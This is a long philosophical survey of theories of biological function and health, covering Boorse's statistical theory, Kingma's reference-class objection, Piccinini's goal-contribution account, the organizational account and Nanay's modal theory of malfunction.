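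On Boorse's earlier view, investigators can choose only among goals that the organism already has, and these don't include dying of a tumour. So although it may seem to, the view doesn't repeat a fault of Cummins's account, which makes functions depend on what investigators want to explain.

### Functions as contributions to goals

Boorse stated his general analysis in 1976, in "Wright on Functions", the paper in which he attacked Larry Wright's definition. Let S be a goal-directed system with the goal G. According to the definition, which Grim quotes, X performs the function Z at a certain time if two things are true:

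1. X is doing Z at that time.
2. X's doing Z makes a causal contribution to G.

The contribution can be accidental. Bourgeois retells Boorse's story of a soldier whose pocket Bible stops a bullet. Staying alive was one of the soldier's goals, so the Bible performed a function, although neither he nor the publisher meant it to. The contribution also does not have to be essential. A heart helps to circulate the blood even if a heart-lung machine is ready to take over.

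People usually want to know what a thing's function is, not just whether it once performed one. Boorse thinks the difference depends mostly on how regularly the thing makes its contribution, and that how regular it must be varies with context. If a soldier's pocket Bible had stopped thirteen bullets over his long career, he could truly say that stopping bullets had been one of its functions. The same approach covers most tools. A chair has no goals of its own, but a chair and the person using it form a system that does. The approach also covers less obvious cases, and Boorse accepted in 2002 that rain has a function in the lives of plants.

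Grim objects that a thing can have a function it never performs. Charlie the crab lives alone in an aquarium and will never meet an aggressor, but his claws are still for warding off aggressors. The ears of Snowball, a deaf white cat, are still for hearing. If having a function means performing it at some time, Boorse's definition gives the wrong result in both cases. The theory Boorse published the following year avoids this by comparing each individual with others of its kind.

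### The four clauses of the 1977 theory

Boorse's main aim in 1977 was to define health, and he defined normal function as a step towards that. The theory has four clauses.

Boorse defines the reference class as "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", specifically an age group of one sex of a species, such as girls aged seven to nine. He needs classes this small because bodies work differently at different ages and in different sexes. Infants' skeletons grow and adults' do not, and adults produce eggs or sperm while infants do not. Not every difference requires a new class. For blood groups, Boorse says that it is typical of human blood to be A, B, AB or O.

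Under the second clause, a part's normal function is "a statistically typical contribution by it" to the survival and reproduction of individuals in the class. The function of the lens of the eye is to focus light on the retina because lenses typically do this, even though some people have cataracts. One squirrel might escape a car because its tail caught in a crack, but protecting squirrels from cars isn't thereby a function of their tails. Charlie's claws and Snowball's ears also get the functions Grim wanted them to have, because claws and ears typically make these contributions in other crabs and cats.

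Boorse requires only that a trait make those who have it more likely to survive than those who don't, so its contribution can be small. The pigment melanin, for example, has the function of absorbing ultraviolet light, even though people who lack it in patches of their skin can live long lives.

Under the third clause, an organism is healthy if each of its parts is ready to perform its normal functions, with "at least typical efficiency", whenever they are typically needed. Readiness matters because many functions are needed only occasionally. Blood needs to clot only after an injury, for example, but someone with haemophilia has a disease even if they are never injured. The words "at least" mean that a distance runner's unusually efficient heart still counts as healthy. Boorse measures efficiency by the benefit to the organism, not by the amount of activity. An overactive thyroid secretes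 more hormone than usual, but its function is to secrete the right amount, so it performs that function badly.

According to the fourth clause, a disease is an internal state that reduces one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency. This definition includes broken bones and gunshot wounds, which few people would call diseases. Boorse (2024) recalls that he replaced "disease" with "pathological condition" in 1987.

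Because the theory applies to each part of the body separately, it can distinguish between people who are equally able overall. Boorse compares an ordinary man with a strong man who has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands secrete too little hormone. Neither can lift a heavy weight, but only the strong man has a pathological condition, because his adrenal glands work less well than is typical. The theory also explains why being unable to make insulin is a disease but being unable to make vitamin C is not, since human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C.

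Boorse admits that the theory doesn't always match medical usage. Some medical sources treat the normal decline of old age and minor deformities that interfere with no function as diseases. The theory counts neither as a disease, in the case of old age because it compares old people with one another. Boorse adds a separate clause about environmental causes to cover damage that almost everyone has, such as lung irritation from polluted air.

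### A worked example

Suppose we measure how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood in a large group of women aged 30 to 39. The results follow a bell curve, with an average of 110 millilitres a minute and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose too that, within this group, faster filtration removes waste better. The three women in the table filter 84, 76 and 30 millilitres a minute. All these measurements are invented.

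| Cut-off | Filtration rate at cut-off | Share of women below it | Woman at 84 | Woman at 76 | Woman at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations below average | 87.5 | 6.7% | Pathological | Pathological | Pathological |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 80 | 2.3% | Normal | Pathological | Pathological |
| 2.5 standard deviations below average | 72.5 | 0.6% | Normal | Normal | Pathological |

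No fact about kidneys determines which row to use. Boorse says that the distance below the average "can only be conventionally chosen", as with any statistical norm applied to something that varies continuously. He thinks that the exact line usually doesn't matter in practice, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. The woman at 30 has such a deficit. Doctors disagree about patients like the other two, and we can't use the theory to classify them until someone has chosen a cut-off.

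Whether a rate is pathological also depends on the reference class. Suppose women aged 70 to 79 average 75 millilitres a minute, with a standard deviation of 12. With the cut-off at two standard deviations, a rate of 76 is pathological in the younger group and slightly better than average in the older one.

If the cut-off depended on how much people minded a deficit, the theory would no longer be value-free. Boorse mentions that one textbook's upper limit for normal blood pressure may reflect higher rates of illness and death above it rather than how many people exceed it. He also considers the suggestion that how large a deficit must be to count as disease varies between functions for reasons of value. If so, he says, health may depend on values "in this minimal way". His alternative is to keep the statistical definition and say that doctors sometimes have good reasons to treat normal conditions.

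### Typical effects and propensities

Boorse's theory is closer to the propensity theory than its name suggests. A trait's contribution has to make survival more likely, which Bigelow and Pargetter also require. Boorse also takes health to be the readiness of parts to function, and readiness is a disposition. Even the word "typical" sometimes has to refer to a disposition. Most bees never sting, so to give the sting a function, Boorse has to mean that bees typically sting when the occasion arises.

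The theories differ over whose dispositions matter. Imagine 1,000 mice of the same age and sex, three of which have a mutation that lets them digest a poisonous seed. In their natural habitat, the mutation raises their chance of surviving the winter from 0.5 to 0.7. On the propensity theory, the new enzyme already has a function in those three mice. On Boorse's 1977 theory, digesting the seed isn't yet a normal function, because it isn't typical. If the mutation spreads to most of the population, it becomes one, even though the enzyme does the same thing as before.

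This difference is smaller than it looks, because the 1977 definition covers only normal functions. On Boorse's general analysis, the three mice's enzyme has a function as soon as it contributes to their survival. Bourgeois reports Boorse's view of a similar case, in which a mutation caused by radiation leads to a person being born with a working bursa of Fabricius, an organ that protects birds from infection. No other human has one, but in 2002 Boorse was willing to say that protecting against infection was its function, and not merely something it happened to do.

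Bigelow and Pargetter object that frequencies are only evidence of functions. To adapt Boorse's squirrel example, suppose that only ten squirrels of a species remain, and that in one freak season eight of them escape death because their tails happen to catch in something. The contribution is now typical, but the tails have no general tendency to save squirrels this way. Boorse could reply that one season is too short. He describes disease as a failure to get as far as the rest of the species has for millennia, which suggests he has a much longer record in mind.

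A longer record makes flukes less likely, but an organ's function in one animal still depends on what happens in other animals. That is odd if functions are supposed to explain survival. If disease had damaged every human heart but one, the remaining heart would keep its owner alive because of what it could do, regardless of the state of the others.

The same feature helps Boorse account for organs that fail. A kidney that can no longer filter blood has no propensity to do so, but filtering is still typical of kidneys in its reference class, so Boorse can say that this kidney ought to filter. Bigelow and Pargetter need another standard for what it ought to do.

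### Kingma's objection to the reference classes

The 1977 theory gives sensible results only if we compare each individual with the right group, or reference class. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes a reference class the right one. Suppose we treat unusually heavy drinkers as a reference class. Damaged livers may be typical of this group, so a heavy drinker with a damaged liver would count as healthy.

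Boorse can't exclude this class on the grounds that its members are ill, because he uses reference classes to define illness. He also can't replace the classes with one norm for the whole species, because a testosterone level that is normal in men is usually a sign of disease in women. And he can't just list the classes he wants, because he claims that facts alone separate health from disease. He needs a fact that justifies dividing people by age and sex but not by drinking.

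Kingma looks for this fact in Boorse's phrase about a natural class of uniform design. If "natural" means found in nature, it also applies to the class of people with pneumonia. If it means common, it excludes queen bees, which are rare but surely need a class of their own, and it includes short-sighted people. "Uniform" doesn't help, because people with the same genetic syndrome can resemble one another closely. "Design" can't mean whatever is encoded in the genes, since that would include Huntington's disease. It might mean variation that natural selection maintains, but selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia. Boorse also denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function.

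Boorse's remarks about race support Kingma. She includes race in her summary of his reference classes. His formal definition leaves race out, but he says elsewhere in the paper that it might sometimes have to be included. He doesn't give a test for deciding when.

Testing groups by how long their members live might exclude heavy drinkers, who die younger than other people of their age, but it could also exclude people of 80, who are more likely to die within a year than people of 30. Boorse wants to treat both ages as healthy classes. A more promising test would be whether a group is a stage or role in the species' normal life cycle. Everyone who lives long enough passes through childhood and old age, human reproduction needs both sexes, and a bee colony needs its queen, but no species needs a class of heavy drinkers. This test is factual and seems to select roughly the classes that Boorse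 wants, but Kingma could ask what fact makes the life cycle the right basis for judging health.

Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones that the concept of health involves. Medicine could have studied something else, he would say, but then it wouldn't have been studying health. She bases this on his 1997 answer to another objection, where he said that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgement, but that this doesn't make the concept of wood evaluative.

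She accepts the reply but thinks it leaves his theory unable to settle the disputes people want to use it for. She imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, though he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. On the XST, it is healthy because it is typical of its class. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory is right, and anyone who answers by citing Boorse's theory has assumed the conclusion. Appealing to medical usage wouldn't help him, since the main medical classifications stopped listing homosexuality as a disorder decades ago.

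Kingma's argument is weakest in its last step, where she moves from the claim that no fact picks out the reference classes to the conclusion that the choice between them is evaluative. Scientists often choose categories because they explain a lot, and physiologists may use age and sex because these account for differences in so many organs. That choice wouldn't have to depend on anyone's view of how people should live. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse on a related point, arguing that naturalists can deny that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology. It also argues that the charge of circularity demands too much of a definition.

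*Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) finds such replies unconvincing. It points out that when doctors diagnose low bone density in children, they adjust the reference class using what they already know about health and disease. This is a problem for anyone who relies on medical practice to supply the classes, because if doctors choose a comparison group partly by asking who is healthy, their practice can't provide an independent definition of health.

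Hausman (2014) offers "friendly amendments" to Boorse's theory, meant to make some of the best-known criticisms irrelevant. On this version, a part is pathological when its functional efficiency is significantly below the statistical norm for a reference class in a benchmark environment. Specifying an environment helps with cases like the trapped miner, whose slow heart is an advantage only because she has so little air. But the definition still relies on a reference class, and it doesn't by itself explain why heavy drinkers don't count as one.

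The objection does less damage to Boorse's theory of function than to his theory of health. Among heavy drinkers, livers typically still remove poisons from the blood, though less efficiently than in other people. Removing poisons is therefore still the liver's function in that class, but the standard of efficiency is lower. The function disappears only in a class whose members have lost the ability altogether. Among people with complete kidney failure, for example, kidneys typically filter nothing, so filtering blood would not be their function. Boorse has to exclude such classes before he can say that a failed kidney has a function it isn't performing.

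## Piccinini's account and the question of which benefits count

Boorse derived functions from goals, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a goal. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of cognitive science, keeps the idea that functions are contributions to goals but gives up the search for that definition. He developed his account with Justin Garson and Corey Maley. Maley and Piccinini (2017) presented one version in *A Unified Mechanistic Account of Teleological Functions*, and Piccinini revised it in his 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*.

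On this account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to the goals of organisms. *Rethinking Biological Functions* lists four biological goals:

- Survival means staying alive and maintaining the body's internal structure.
- Development means growing into a mature organism.
- Reproduction means producing offspring.
- Helping means assisting others, who may be offspring, other relatives, unrelated organisms or even members of other species.

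*Functional Mechanisms*, the chapter of Piccinini's book that sets out the theory, also allows for nonbiological goals, which matter mostly for artifacts.

On Piccinini's account, as on Boorse's, a heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because other hearts regularly pump. Piccinini also needs reference classes, so Kingma's question about how to choose them still arises.

### Where the list of goals comes from

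*Rethinking Biological Functions* rejects the older definition because being goal-directed seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having parts with functions. The kidneys that reliably keep an animal's blood at a deadly water level show that it isn't sufficient. It may not be necessary either, because some very simple organisms, perhaps retroviruses, may not adjust to disturbances enough to have many goals in the older sense, as Capraru suggests in *Teleological functional explanations*. Their parts still seem to have functions.

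A list of goals avoids both problems. But the older definition also determined which outcomes are an organism's goals, so without it Piccinini needs another reason for choosing these four.

The list has changed over time. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, which summarises an early draft by Maley and Piccinini, gives survival and inclusive fitness as the main examples of organisms' goals. Inclusive fitness combines an organism's own reproduction with its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. This already covers helping relatives, so the most important later addition was helping unrelated organisms.

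Piccinini has justified the list in two ways. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes biological goals as those that populations must pursue to continue existing. This is plausible for survival, development and reproduction, but not for helping. Many sea urchins release their eggs and sperm into the water and do nothing more for their young, yet their populations persist.

Piccinini's other justification, as Rubner (2023) reports in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, comes from his 2020 book, where he argues that an organism's goals are the capacities that "individuate living organisms as a kind", meaning those that distinguish living things from non-living ones. Mules are alive but can't usually reproduce, though Piccinini could reply that reproduction is characteristic of living things in general. That reply doesn't work for helping, since many living things help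 no one and many machines are helpful. So three of the goals have a reasonable justification, but helping seems to be included by stipulation.

This affects which functions the account recognises. Zebras' muscles regularly feed lions, which helps members of another species. If helping is one of a zebra's goals, feeding lions seems to be a function of its muscles. The obvious reply is that zebras do all they can to avoid feeding lions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* partly supports this reply, since it describes organisms as spending energy and resources on their goals. But to find out what a zebra is spending its energy on, we have to see how its behaviour changes when lions approach. The older definitions relied on this kind of evidence, so Piccinini may still need something like them.

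Rubner counts as a goal any capacity that a system exercises at some level of organisation, rather than relying on a fixed list. Examples are an organism's ability to maintain itself and the circulatory system's ability to carry oxygen. Scientists choose which capacity to explain, but whether the system has it, and how each part contributes to it, are matters of fact. However, bodies also have the capacity to develop cancer. Unless Rubner can explain why this capacity isn't a goal, tumours will have functions on his account, as they do on Cummins's.

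### Headaches, heat and bullets

A trait can contribute to a goal by luck, even if everyone agrees on which goals count. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes an office worker who gets a headache and goes to a pharmacy for painkillers. A bomb destroys the office while the worker is out. The headache saves the worker's life, but headaches don't have the function of saving people from bombs, because they don't do so regularly.

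Sperm show that "regularly" can't simply mean "often". Their function is to fertilise eggs, though almost none of them do. Garson and Piccinini dealt with this in 2014 by defining functions in terms of probability. On the definition that Rubner quotes, a trait has the function of doing F within a reference class if two things are true:

1. The probability that the trait contributes to survival or inclusive fitness is non-negligible.
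2. Given that it does contribute, the probability that it does so by doing F is non-negligible.

A sperm that contributes to reproduction almost certainly does so by fertilising an egg, so the second probability is close to 1. To see how this might exclude the bomb, suppose 1,000 headaches in every million help someone survive, 999 by making a sick person rest and one by getting someone away from a bomb. Given that a headache helps, the probability that it helps by getting someone away from a bomb is only 0.001.

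But if headaches never helped anyone except by saving them from bombs, this probability would be 1, and only the first condition could exclude the function. The chance that a given headache will save someone from a bomb is tiny, but so is the chance that a given sperm will fertilise an egg, since a man may release more than 100 million at once. A threshold low enough to include sperm might include headaches too. Garson and Piccinini amended the definition to consider only occasions when a trait does contribute. This works better for sperm, but it removes the condition that might have excluded headaches.

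Rubner thinks "non-negligible" is too weak in the second condition as well, since it would make helping doctors diagnose disease a function of the heart. He requires instead that, in given circumstances, nearly all traits of that type that contribute to the goal do so in that way.

Because Rubner's definition mentions circumstances, the headache example is still a problem for it. Suppose people are in a building that is about to explode, and the nearest pharmacy is a safe distance away. In those circumstances, nearly all the headaches that help anyone survive do so by sending them to the pharmacy. Rubner requires the circumstances to be distinct from the trait itself, and these are. He could say that no biologist would care about such a function, but his definition would still count sending people to the pharmacy as a function of headaches in those circumstances.

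Heat from neurons raises a different kind of problem. *Rethinking Biological Functions* treats it as a by-product that, unlike the signals neurons transmit, doesn't contribute to any biological goal. But the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and nearly all of that becomes heat. In cold weather this heat always helps to keep a person warm, so it seems to contribute regularly to survival.

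Critics of the account raised the case of neurons, whose heat helps warm the body. Dong and Piccinini (2024) responded in *Rethinking Functions* that their account excludes incidental benefits because these aren't regular enough. For example, hair might slow a bullet, but it doesn't reliably help anyone survive by doing so. This reply works for hair because people are rarely shot, but it doesn't apply to heat, which neurons produce constantly. It might be better to accept that warming the body is a minor function of neurons.

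### What natural selection could act on

Dong and Piccinini admit that "regular enough" is vague and think this may be acceptable. They also suggest making it more precise by counting an effect as a function if it is "regular and impactful enough that natural selection could act on it". This selectability criterion gives the right result for sperm. A male whose sperm can't fertilise eggs has no offspring, so selection acts strongly on the ability to fertilise, even though each sperm has almost no chance of doing so. The criterion also rules out saving people from bombs as a function of headaches, because selection could hardly act on that tendency.

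They stress that this reverses the selected-effects account, since on their view selection can favour an effect because it is a function.

Fabian Hundertmark, one of the critics, replied in the comments that the account then can't avoid selection, since only things that selection could act on would have functions. He is right that the definition now depends on selection, but it depends on what selection could do rather than what it has done, so a new trait can still have a function immediately. Researchers also don't need to know a trait's history, which *Teleological Functions*, a summary of the theory in the 2020 book, presents as one of the account's advantages.

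The larger problem is that Dong and Piccinini seem to explain selectability and function in terms of each other. If a function is just an effect that selection could favour, then saying that selection can favour an effect because it is a function is uninformative. They could avoid this by saying that the benefit to the organism explains why selection can favour the effect, and that the criterion only specifies how large and regular the benefit must be.

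The advantage required then depends on the size of the population, because when an advantage is very small, chance has more influence than selection on whether the trait spreads. As a rule of thumb, selection prevails when the advantage is greater than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the size of the breeding population. Suppose a trait gives its bearers an advantage of 0.0001, meaning 0.01% more offspring on average. Selection can't effectively favour the trait in a population of 1,000, where the threshold is 0.0005, but it can in a population of a million, where the threshold is 0.0000005. The trait would therefore have a function only in the larger population, even though it does the same thing for each animal in both.

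Capraru makes a similar objection to Griffiths's time limit on the selected-effects account, asking why population size should affect whether a trait still has its function. Dong and Piccinini could say that an effect is a function if selection could act on it in a population of some size, but then almost any regular benefit would qualify, including heat from neurons.

The criterion also conflicts with the fourth biological goal. If an animal helps unrelated animals to its own detriment, and neither it nor its relatives gain anything, selection will usually work against the trait responsible. Selection still acts on the trait, but Dong and Piccinini presumably mean that selection must be able to favour it, which is how Hundertmark restates their view. Helping would then give a trait a function only when it also benefited the helper or its relatives, and the list of goals would in effect go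 back to survival and inclusive fitness.

Hundertmark also asks whether some traits of a given type must actually produce an effect for it to be their function. If not, traits could have functions they cannot perform. Releasing mature eggs would be a function of the womb, for example, because selection could favour wombs that did it. If some traits must produce the effect, the womb has no such function, but an epidemic that disabled every organ of one type might deprive them all of their function. Dong and Piccinini say that functions last as long as the underlying capacity does. On this view, releasing eggs is not a function of the womb, but a function still requires that someone have the capacity.

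### New traits

Like Bigelow and Pargetter, Piccinini sees his account's treatment of new traits as an advantage. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new type of sugar. On his account, the enzyme responsible immediately has the function of digesting this sugar.

Rubner reaches the same conclusion with a theory based on typical contributions. On Boorse's 1977 theory, a rare new enzyme can't yet have a normal function. Rubner avoids this by comparing the enzyme only with other enzymes of its own type. If there is just one, what it does is automatically typical. He accepts that we may later have to stop attributing the function to it, if the enzyme spreads and most copies turn out not to help. The result also depends on how we sort traits into types. If the enzyme is an unusual version of an old type rather than the first of a new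 one, its contribution isn't typical.

Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue in *Selection is Inescapable* that the selected-effects account can give most mutations a function, because new traits usually develop in small steps from old ones and inherit their functions. Early eyes were patches of cells that detected light. Later, a fold in the patch made it sensitive to the light's direction. At first, they say, the folded patch's function was still to detect light, and sensing direction was a lucky side effect. Sensing direction became a function once selection had favoured folded patches for it. If a mutation produced something wholly new, they think it would have no function, only accidental benefits.

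This works well for the eye because the folded patch still does its old job. It may not work as well for the bacterium, whose new enzyme probably comes from one that digested another sugar and so inherits the function of digesting that sugar. If the mutation has destroyed this ability, the enzyme counts as malfunctioning, even while it keeps the bacterium alive where only the new sugar is available. Hundertmark and colleagues can accept this, since they separate what a trait is supposed to do from what happens to be useful. But most biologists would probably say that the enzyme's function had changed, not that the enzyme was broken.

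Dong and Piccinini reply with the example of horizontal gene transfer, in which an organism acquires genes other than by inheriting them from a parent. Bacteria can take up DNA from their surroundings, receive it from other bacteria, or get it from viruses carrying it from elsewhere. A bacterium that acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance this way can survive the antibiotic immediately. They say that the gene therefore immediately has the function of conferring resistance, however the bacterium acquired it.

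Hundertmark points out that the gene may have its own history of selection. Dong and Piccinini had already admitted this, but they think the important point is that the recipient didn't get the trait through selection. It isn't clear why this matters. The gene is a copy of earlier genes that spread because they protected bacteria from antibiotics, so defenders of the selected-effects account can say that it has the same function in its new host.

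The example would be stronger if the gene did something different after the transfer. Suppose a gene makes a pump that removes a poisonous metal from one species of bacterium, and in another species the same pump happens to remove an antibiotic. The pump's history would give it the function of removing the metal, but it would benefit its new host by removing the antibiotic. The transfer adds nothing to the earlier disagreement, in which one side thinks an immediate benefit is enough for a function and the other thinks it is only good luck.

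### Old mechanisms in new settings

In 2025 Piccinini offered a different argument in *Function Drives Structural Development*. Skin grafted onto a wound needs a blood supply. Cells in the graft and the surrounding tissue release signals, including the protein VEGF. Small blood vessels in the graft join those around it, and new vessels then grow into the graft, guided by the signals and by differences in blood pressure. Similarly, after some brain injuries, surviving neurons grow new connections and restore some lost abilities.

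Piccinini describes these as cases in which function drives changes in structure. The new vessels may at first cause excessive blood pressure in places, which falls later as blood takes other routes. He argues that the raised pressure is just one more effect on the causal-role account, but a fault for the body to correct on his own, since it doesn't contribute to the organism's goals. He thinks the selected-effects account does better than the causal-role account, because the signals are ancient adaptations. But they presumably didn't evolve for skin grafts, and he thinks only the goal-contribution account lets us say that they are still performing their functions there.

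This underestimates the selected-effects account, which can describe functions in general terms. Capraru summarises Millikan's example of a chameleon that enters a place whose shade of green none of its ancestors encountered. The mechanisms that change its colour have the general function of matching it to its surroundings, so they now have the function of matching it to this green. Likewise, if the cells' signals evolved to restore blood to damaged tissue, they can have that function in a graft.

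Tumours make it harder to say that function drives the growth. Many tumours also release VEGF, and blood vessels grow into them as a result. The mechanism is much the same as in the graft, but here it harms the patient. The signal drives the growth in both cases, whether or not the result contributes to the organism's goals. Piccinini accepts that ordinary causes underlie the whole process, so his claim must be that the body has such mechanisms because they usually serve its goals. The selected-effects account also explains why the body has them.

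### Parts that maintain the whole

Piccinini lists survival as a goal, but Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to explain why it is one. They begin with systems that help to maintain themselves. Burning produces a candle flame, and the flame sustains the burning by vaporising wax, drawing in oxygen and keeping the temperature high enough. They call this kind of circular dependence "closure". A system with closure has to behave in certain ways or it will cease to exist, and they think this gives it a goal regardless of an observer's interests.

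Few people would say that parts of a flame have functions, so Mossio and colleagues add a further requirement. On their definition, a trait has a function if three things are true:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
2. The system's organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

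The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body alive by pumping blood, the body keeps the heart alive, and the body has lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different things. A flame fails the third condition because everything in it contributes to the same overall process. Oxygen helps to maintain an animal's body but fails the second condition because the body doesn't produce it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful but not functional. This seems better than Boorse's view that even rain has a function in the lives of plants.

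Garson objects that the account is too liberal. A part can help to maintain a system that maintains it in return, even if its contribution seems to be only a lucky benefit. Mossio and colleagues themselves discuss the example of the nose. Noses hold up glasses, which help people to look after themselves and so keep their noses alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that holding up glasses may be a function of the nose, though only a "secondary" one. Its primary function is to warm and moisten air, which belongs to a more basic way of staying alive. They also allow the heart's noise to have a secondary function in diagnosis.

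This ranks functions, but it doesn't separate them from lucky effects, such as the standard example of the nose holding up glasses. Mossio and colleagues also say it doesn't matter how often a trait makes its contribution. The headache that saved the office worker may therefore have had a secondary function, since the worker's body produced it and survived because of it. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the organizational account as mostly compatible with Piccinini's, but the two conflict on this point, because Piccinini relies on regularity to exclude the headache.

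The organizational account has the opposite problem with reproduction. Sperm do nothing to maintain the man who produces them, so on this account they have no function within his body. Mossio and colleagues suggest that they have one within a larger system made up of successive generations, but admit that a theory of such systems has yet to be worked out. Capraru cites an argument by Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez that the organizational account can explain these functions only by becoming a historical account like the selected-effects one. If today's sperm have their function because earlier sperm helped to produce the men who make them, then that function seems to depend on history. Piccinini avoids this difficulty by putting reproduction on his list, but then he has to justify the list.

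### Whose goal counts

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a parasite that infects mice and other rodents but reproduces sexually only in cats. Capraru describes how infected rodents seek out cats and get eaten, which passes the parasite on. This behaviour seems to have the function of getting the parasite into a cat. But as Capraru points out, the behaviour doesn't help maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together, so it has no function on the organizational account as it stands.

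On Piccinini's account, whether the mouse's behaviour has a function depends on whose goals count. The behaviour doesn't contribute to the mouse's survival, development or reproduction, but it does help the parasite and feed the cat. Piccinini's fourth goal includes helping members of other species. Even so, it would be absurd to say that the behaviour has a function because mice have the goal of helping parasites and cats.

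It makes more sense to say that the behaviour contributes to the parasite's own reproduction. Piccinini's definition mentions the goals of organisms but does not require the organism to be the one whose body contains the trait. But if any organism's goals can count, zebras' muscles have the function of feeding lions, since they contribute to the lions' survival.

Piccinini could use the selectability criterion here and count an organism's goals only if selection on that organism could favour the trait. Parasites may differ genetically in how strongly they affect mice, and selection could favour those that send more mice to cats. Lions have no genes that make zebras grow larger muscles, so selection on lions can't favour larger muscles in zebras. This restriction would give the right result in both cases, but it would make his account depend even more on selection.

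Capraru's own solution combines history with contribution to goals. On this theory, a trait's function depends on its "originators", the organisms or other systems that produced it. The parasite produces the change in the mouse's behaviour, so the parasite's goals are the ones that count. The mouse also helps produce the behaviour, but earlier behaviour of this kind didn't help mice reach any of their goals.

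Capraru uses "homestate" for a goal in the older sense. A flame bent by the wind becomes upright again, but being upright isn't a homestate of the flame, because outside forces straighten it and it makes no adjustment of its own. On Capraru's definition, a trait has the function of causing an effect if the explanation of the trait's origin places it under a norm to cause that effect and so contribute to its originators' homestates.

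A norm here is only a standard that a trait can fail to meet. To find the norm for a pig's ears, we look at which effects of its ancestors' ears helped those ancestors survive. We give more weight to recent ancestors, and count the effects whose weighted frequency isn't negligible. Hearing counts, but a use that helped only very distant ancestors does not, which is how Capraru explains why ostrich wings no longer have the function of flight.

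The theory requires a history of useful effects but not a history of natural selection. Capraru supports this with an example from Philip Kitcher. A population of moths has a wing pattern that hides them from predators. Recently a few moths have had better patterns, but those moths all happened to die when someone sprayed insecticide. The common pattern has therefore persisted by accident rather than by selection. Its function still seems to be camouflage, which is a problem for selected-effects theorists who count only recent selection. On Capraru's theory, the pattern has this function because it helped the moths' recent ancestors survive.

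Capraru's account doesn't require selection, so it has to exclude lucky benefits in another way. Suppose a pig's ears once frightened off a wolf by looking strange in the moonlight, and the pig survived to have descendants. Its escape is one of the causes of its descendants' ears, but Capraru says that it doesn't explain them, just as the marriage of Emperor Franz Joseph's parents doesn't explain the First World War. Explanation comes in degrees, so if pigs' ears frightened wolves often enough, frightening wolves would gradually become one of their functions. This seems sensible, but it again raises the question of how regular a benefit has to be, and Capraru accepts that the answer is somewhat vague.

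Because the theory relies on history, it assigns no functions to the parts of an accidental double, and the bacterium's new enzyme has no function for at least a generation. It isn't clear how much homestates add to the theory in biology. Some organisms may be too simple to have enough homestates of their own, so Capraru treats evolution itself as an originator, with the fitness of organisms as its homestate. But evolution helps produce every inherited trait. If its homestate counts, any past contribution to fitness that helps explain a trait is enough for a function, whether or not the organism itself has goals.

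## Malfunction: rates, situations and epidemics

Capraru uses a trait's history to set the standard for whether it is malfunctioning. A forward-looking theory has to base this standard on the present, which is hardest when a trait has stopped working. Suppose disease has damaged a patient's heart so badly that it can't pump, and a machine is keeping the patient alive. Functions depend on what traits are disposed to do, according to a forward-looking theory, and this heart has no disposition to pump. Doctors still describe it as failing, which suggests that pumping is still its function.

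A malfunctioning trait has a function that it can't perform, so if traits have only the functions they can perform, nothing ever malfunctions. Cummins accepts this result, and in 2002 Boorse came close to accepting it. He said that if a woman's heart can't pump blood, pumping isn't its function, but only the normal function of hearts, meaning what hearts typically contribute. Calling her heart diseased then means that it can't do what other hearts do. This gives doctors a standard, but it depends on the condition of other people's hearts.

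Bigelow and Pargetter could also appeal to hearts as a type. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, points out that they sometimes describe a function as the propensity of a particular trait and sometimes as the propensity of a type. He agrees with Peter Godfrey-Smith that only the version about types is plausible. On that version, the patient's heart is for pumping because hearts in general tend to aid survival by pumping. If "in general" means the average of all hearts, including damaged ones, the theory becomes statistical, which Bigelow and Pargetter wanted to avoid. If it means hearts in good condition, they have to define good condition without mentioning function.

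### What a trait would do

Nanay objects to every theory that relies on types, because he doesn't think we can sort traits into types without already knowing their functions. We can't sort them by shape and structure, because a malformed heart is still a heart. We can't sort them by common descent either, because an eagle's wings share their ancestry with the forelegs of ancient amphibians, which had a different function. Counting only recent ancestors would separate the wings from the forelegs, but it would also separate the eagle's eyes from the amphibian's, which seem to be of the same type. Nanay thinks the difference is that selection went on favouring eyes for the same activity but began to favour forelimbs for a different one. If so, we are using functions to define types, so we can't also use types to define functions.

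This may be less serious than he thinks. Anatomists could identify hearts long before Harvey discovered what they do, presumably by their position, connections and development. A damaged heart usually keeps enough of these features to count as a heart. Historical theories need a similar solution. *Malfunction Defended*, in which Sullivan-Bissett replies to Davies, accepts that historical theories need adjusting and proposes two conditions for belonging to a functional kind.

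Nanay's solution is to define the function of a single trait by what would happen if that trait performed it. Philosophers call each complete way that things might have been a "possible world", and some possible worlds are closer to the actual one than others. On Nanay's definition, doing F is a function of a trait if two things are true:

1. In some relatively close world, the trait does F and this contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness.
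2. That world is closer to ours than any world in which the trait does F without contributing.

The patient's heart isn't pumping, but the patient would be better off if it were. Pumping is therefore its function, and the heart is malfunctioning. The accidental double's heart has the same function, since history isn't part of the definition.

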